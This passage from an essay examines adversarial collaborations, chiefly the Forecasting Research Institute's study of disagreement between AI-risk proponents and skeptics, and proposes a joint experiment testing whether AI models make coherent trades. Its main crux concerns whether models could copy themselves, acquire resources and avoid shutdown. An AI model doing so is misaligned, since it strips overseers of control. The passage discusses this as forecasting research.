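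Kahneman later joined another collaboration, with Mellers again helping the two sides. He and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year, but Matthew Killingsworth had found in 2021 that it keeps rising. When Kahneman and Killingsworth analyzed the data together, they found that happiness levels off for roughly the unhappiest fifth of people and keeps rising for most others.

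*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes et al., 2025) addressed a question much like the one about proponents and skeptics. It tested whether conservatives, or people at both political extremes, are worse at changing their beliefs to fit evidence. Its two preregistered studies had 6,181 participants in total and found very small differences. This result is closer to Ditto's view of political bias than to Jost's.

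In all of these disputes, researchers could collect or reanalyze the relevant data fairly quickly. Nobody can do that for human extinction.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which produced the 3% and 0.38% estimates of extinction risk, gave participants incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't had time to absorb the case for AI risk, so the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

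The study had 11 skeptics and 11 proponents (its term is "concerned"). The skeptics had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The proponents were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI, and the institute expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. To find them, it started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

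Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median proponent 31. Participants debated on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two tried to summarize each other's views. The skeptics also read essays on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on the subject. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no matching program of skeptical reading for the proponents, so the study tested the skeptics' willingness to listen more thoroughly than it tested the proponents'.

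For the main question, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answers.

| | Proponents | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, first forecast | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, final forecast | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% |
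| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The groups agreed that very capable AI was coming this century. They disagreed about how soon it would become more powerful than humanity and about whether it would have any reason to kill everyone.

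Six proponents lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the discussions seem to have caused little of this change. Three of the six attributed it to how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, which had just come out. Only one mentioned something closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species went extinct after humans arose.

### Looking for cruxes

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. They and the organizers came up with about 250 candidate questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was.

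The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, the group behind the trial with software developers, or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild." Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (proponent) | Gap |
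|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A "yes" would push them further apart. Combining their forecasts gives it a probability of about 22%, so the gap they should expect is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. The best crux would therefore close the gap by only about one point. (On the study's own logarithmic measure, it removes about 5% of their disagreement.)

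Several subjects on which both camps borrow findings did worse. Learning whether the US economy would average more than 4% growth through 2030 wouldn't change the median participant's forecast in either group. The median proponent gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. But ten participants said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI was close. Economists could therefore settle a dispute about growth without bringing the two camps any closer on the risk of catastrophe.

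### Who has the burden of proof?

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics said it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Proponents said it was the claim that humans would keep living safely alongside something smarter than they are.

One proponent, under the alias Teshi, described how this affects the arithmetic. Skeptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while proponents multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. If extinction takes six independent steps, each with a one-in-three chance, the risk is about 0.14%. If survival takes six independent successes, each 90% likely, the risk is about 47%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the dispute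 is over which list describes the world and whether its items are independent.

The skeptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the proponents distrusted historical comparisons for something as new as advanced AI. Each group could defend its standard in general terms, but the standard also happened to favor its own conclusion. A skeptic who consistently distrusts long theoretical arguments should be just as wary of reassurances based on the theory of comparative advantage.

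### Whose forecasts were better?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. On four AI questions, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

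A proponent who cited only the AI results would leave out that experts were less accurate than superforecasters about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

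This result weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% on the grounds that trained forecasters beat experts, since here they didn't. It doesn't support the experts' 3% either, because the institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. The four AI questions also aren't four independent tests, because the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models could explain most of the errors.

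### Why beliefs barely moved

A difference in priors explains more of the 2023 result than misunderstanding, which is an unlikely explanation because each group could list the other's main arguments well. To go from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and conversation rarely provides that. Skeptics who expected to move far would also be inconsistent, because someone at 0.1% who thought there was more than a 10% chance of later rising to 1% should already be above 0.1%.

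Different priors don't fully explain the disagreement, because people can also learn from the fact that a thoughtful opponent disagrees. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people with the same prior can't keep disagreeing once each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows, and so on. These participants kept disagreeing, partly because they didn't trust each other's judgment. If at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030, the median proponent's forecast would drop to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question wouldn't change their forecasts.

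Distrust like that can be reasonable or biased, and a move from 0.10% to 0.12% is consistent with either. The recorded forecasts could provide a better test in 2030. The median skeptic said that a "yes" on the METR question would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%. If METR reports those abilities and the skeptics stay at 0.1%, citing flaws in the test that they never mentioned in 2023, that will look like asymmetric scrutiny. One skeptic raised objections in advance, including that models might only barely have the abilities, and could fairly repeat them. Bias will be harder to detect in proponents, because a "no" should lower the median proponent's estimate only from 25% to about 23%.

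This test assumes that people can predict their own reactions, which the study gives reason to doubt. One question was about two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. The median proponent put the chance of catastrophe after such events at 37% in a ten-minute forecast and 17% in an hour-long one. Proponents also mostly said that new AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because of the policy response to AI.

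The lack of good near-term evidence also contributed to the disagreement, since no crux removed much of it. But participants considered the questions one at a time, so the study can't show how much several surprises together would change their views.

### A joint test of AI coherence

The two camps might collaborate more productively on a borrowed finding than on extinction itself. The coherence argument is a good candidate because it predicts how capable AI will choose, and the existing studies of AI models didn't test those predictions with a series of trades.

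**Participants.** The organizers should choose people for their predictions about coherence, because views on catastrophe are a poor guide to those predictions. Thornley, for example, works on AI safety but rejects the coherence argument. The group could include a researcher who worked on *Utility Engineering*, one who worked on *Incoherent Values?*, and someone who accepts Thornley's argument. The arbiter could be an experimental economist with no public position on AI risk.

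The institute picked people who seemed collaborative, which keeps a project going but may leave out those whose agreement would impress the rest of their camp. Each camp could instead publicly nominate its own participants before the study. The camp would then find it harder to say afterward that a participant who conceded a point had never represented it.

The first measure would be how often a model ends up with a dominated outcome. Suppose a model manages supplies for a clinic and starts with 10 boxes of gloves and 10 of masks. It can swap 4 boxes of gloves for 3 of masks, and later 3 of masks for 3 of gloves. If it accepts both offers, it has 9 boxes of gloves and 10 of masks, when refusing both would have left it with 10 of each. Both camps can accept this measure because it doesn't require anyone to guess the model's utility function. The model should see all the offers at the start,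 since surprise offers can lead even an agent with complete preferences to a dominated outcome.

The second measure would test for preferential gaps. Suppose a model picks each of two clinic projects about half the time, and researchers then make one project slightly cheaper. If the model still splits its choices about evenly, that suggests a gap rather than indifference. The researchers would also need to check that the model prefers the cheaper version of a project to the original, to make sure it notices the saving.

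**Predictions.** Someone who accepts the coherence argument should predict that more capable models will have fewer losses and fewer gaps. Someone persuaded by Thornley should say that losses can disappear while gaps remain. A skeptic who thinks AI models are simply inconsistent should expect losses to persist. Before the study, all of them could sign a table like this:

| | Gaps become rare in more capable models | Gaps remain common |
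|---|---|---|
| **Losses become rare** | Evidence for the coherence argument's conclusion, though not for its claim that avoiding losses requires it | Models can avoid losses without complete preferences, as Thornley argued |
| **Losses remain common** | Complete preferences aren't enough to prevent losses, perhaps because models plan badly | Evidence against the prediction that capability brings coherence, at least so far |

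Participants should also agree on numbers for "rare" and "common," or they will argue about them later.

People with reputations to protect may agree on a test that neither side risks losing, such as three simple trades that every recent model would get right. The arbiter can help prevent this by asking each side how likely it thinks each result is. Suppose one side gives an 80% chance that losses will become rare and the other gives 30%. An undecided observer should then move to 73% confidence in the first side if losses become rare, and to 22% if they don't. If the sides had said 95% and 90%, the same result would move the observer only to 51%. The arbiter could reject any test where the predictions are less than, say, 40 percentage points apart.

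A test can also be trivial because it appears in the models' training data. That data probably includes papers about money pumps, so the trades should look like ordinary work. The participants could commit to repeating the study on models that no company has released yet.

Finally, each participant should record how much each result would change their view of the coherence argument and, separately, their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The results may barely change anyone's estimate of that risk, because Thornley thinks that AI without complete preferences could still be dangerous, and a skeptic can accept that a model trades sensibly without believing that it wants to take over the world.
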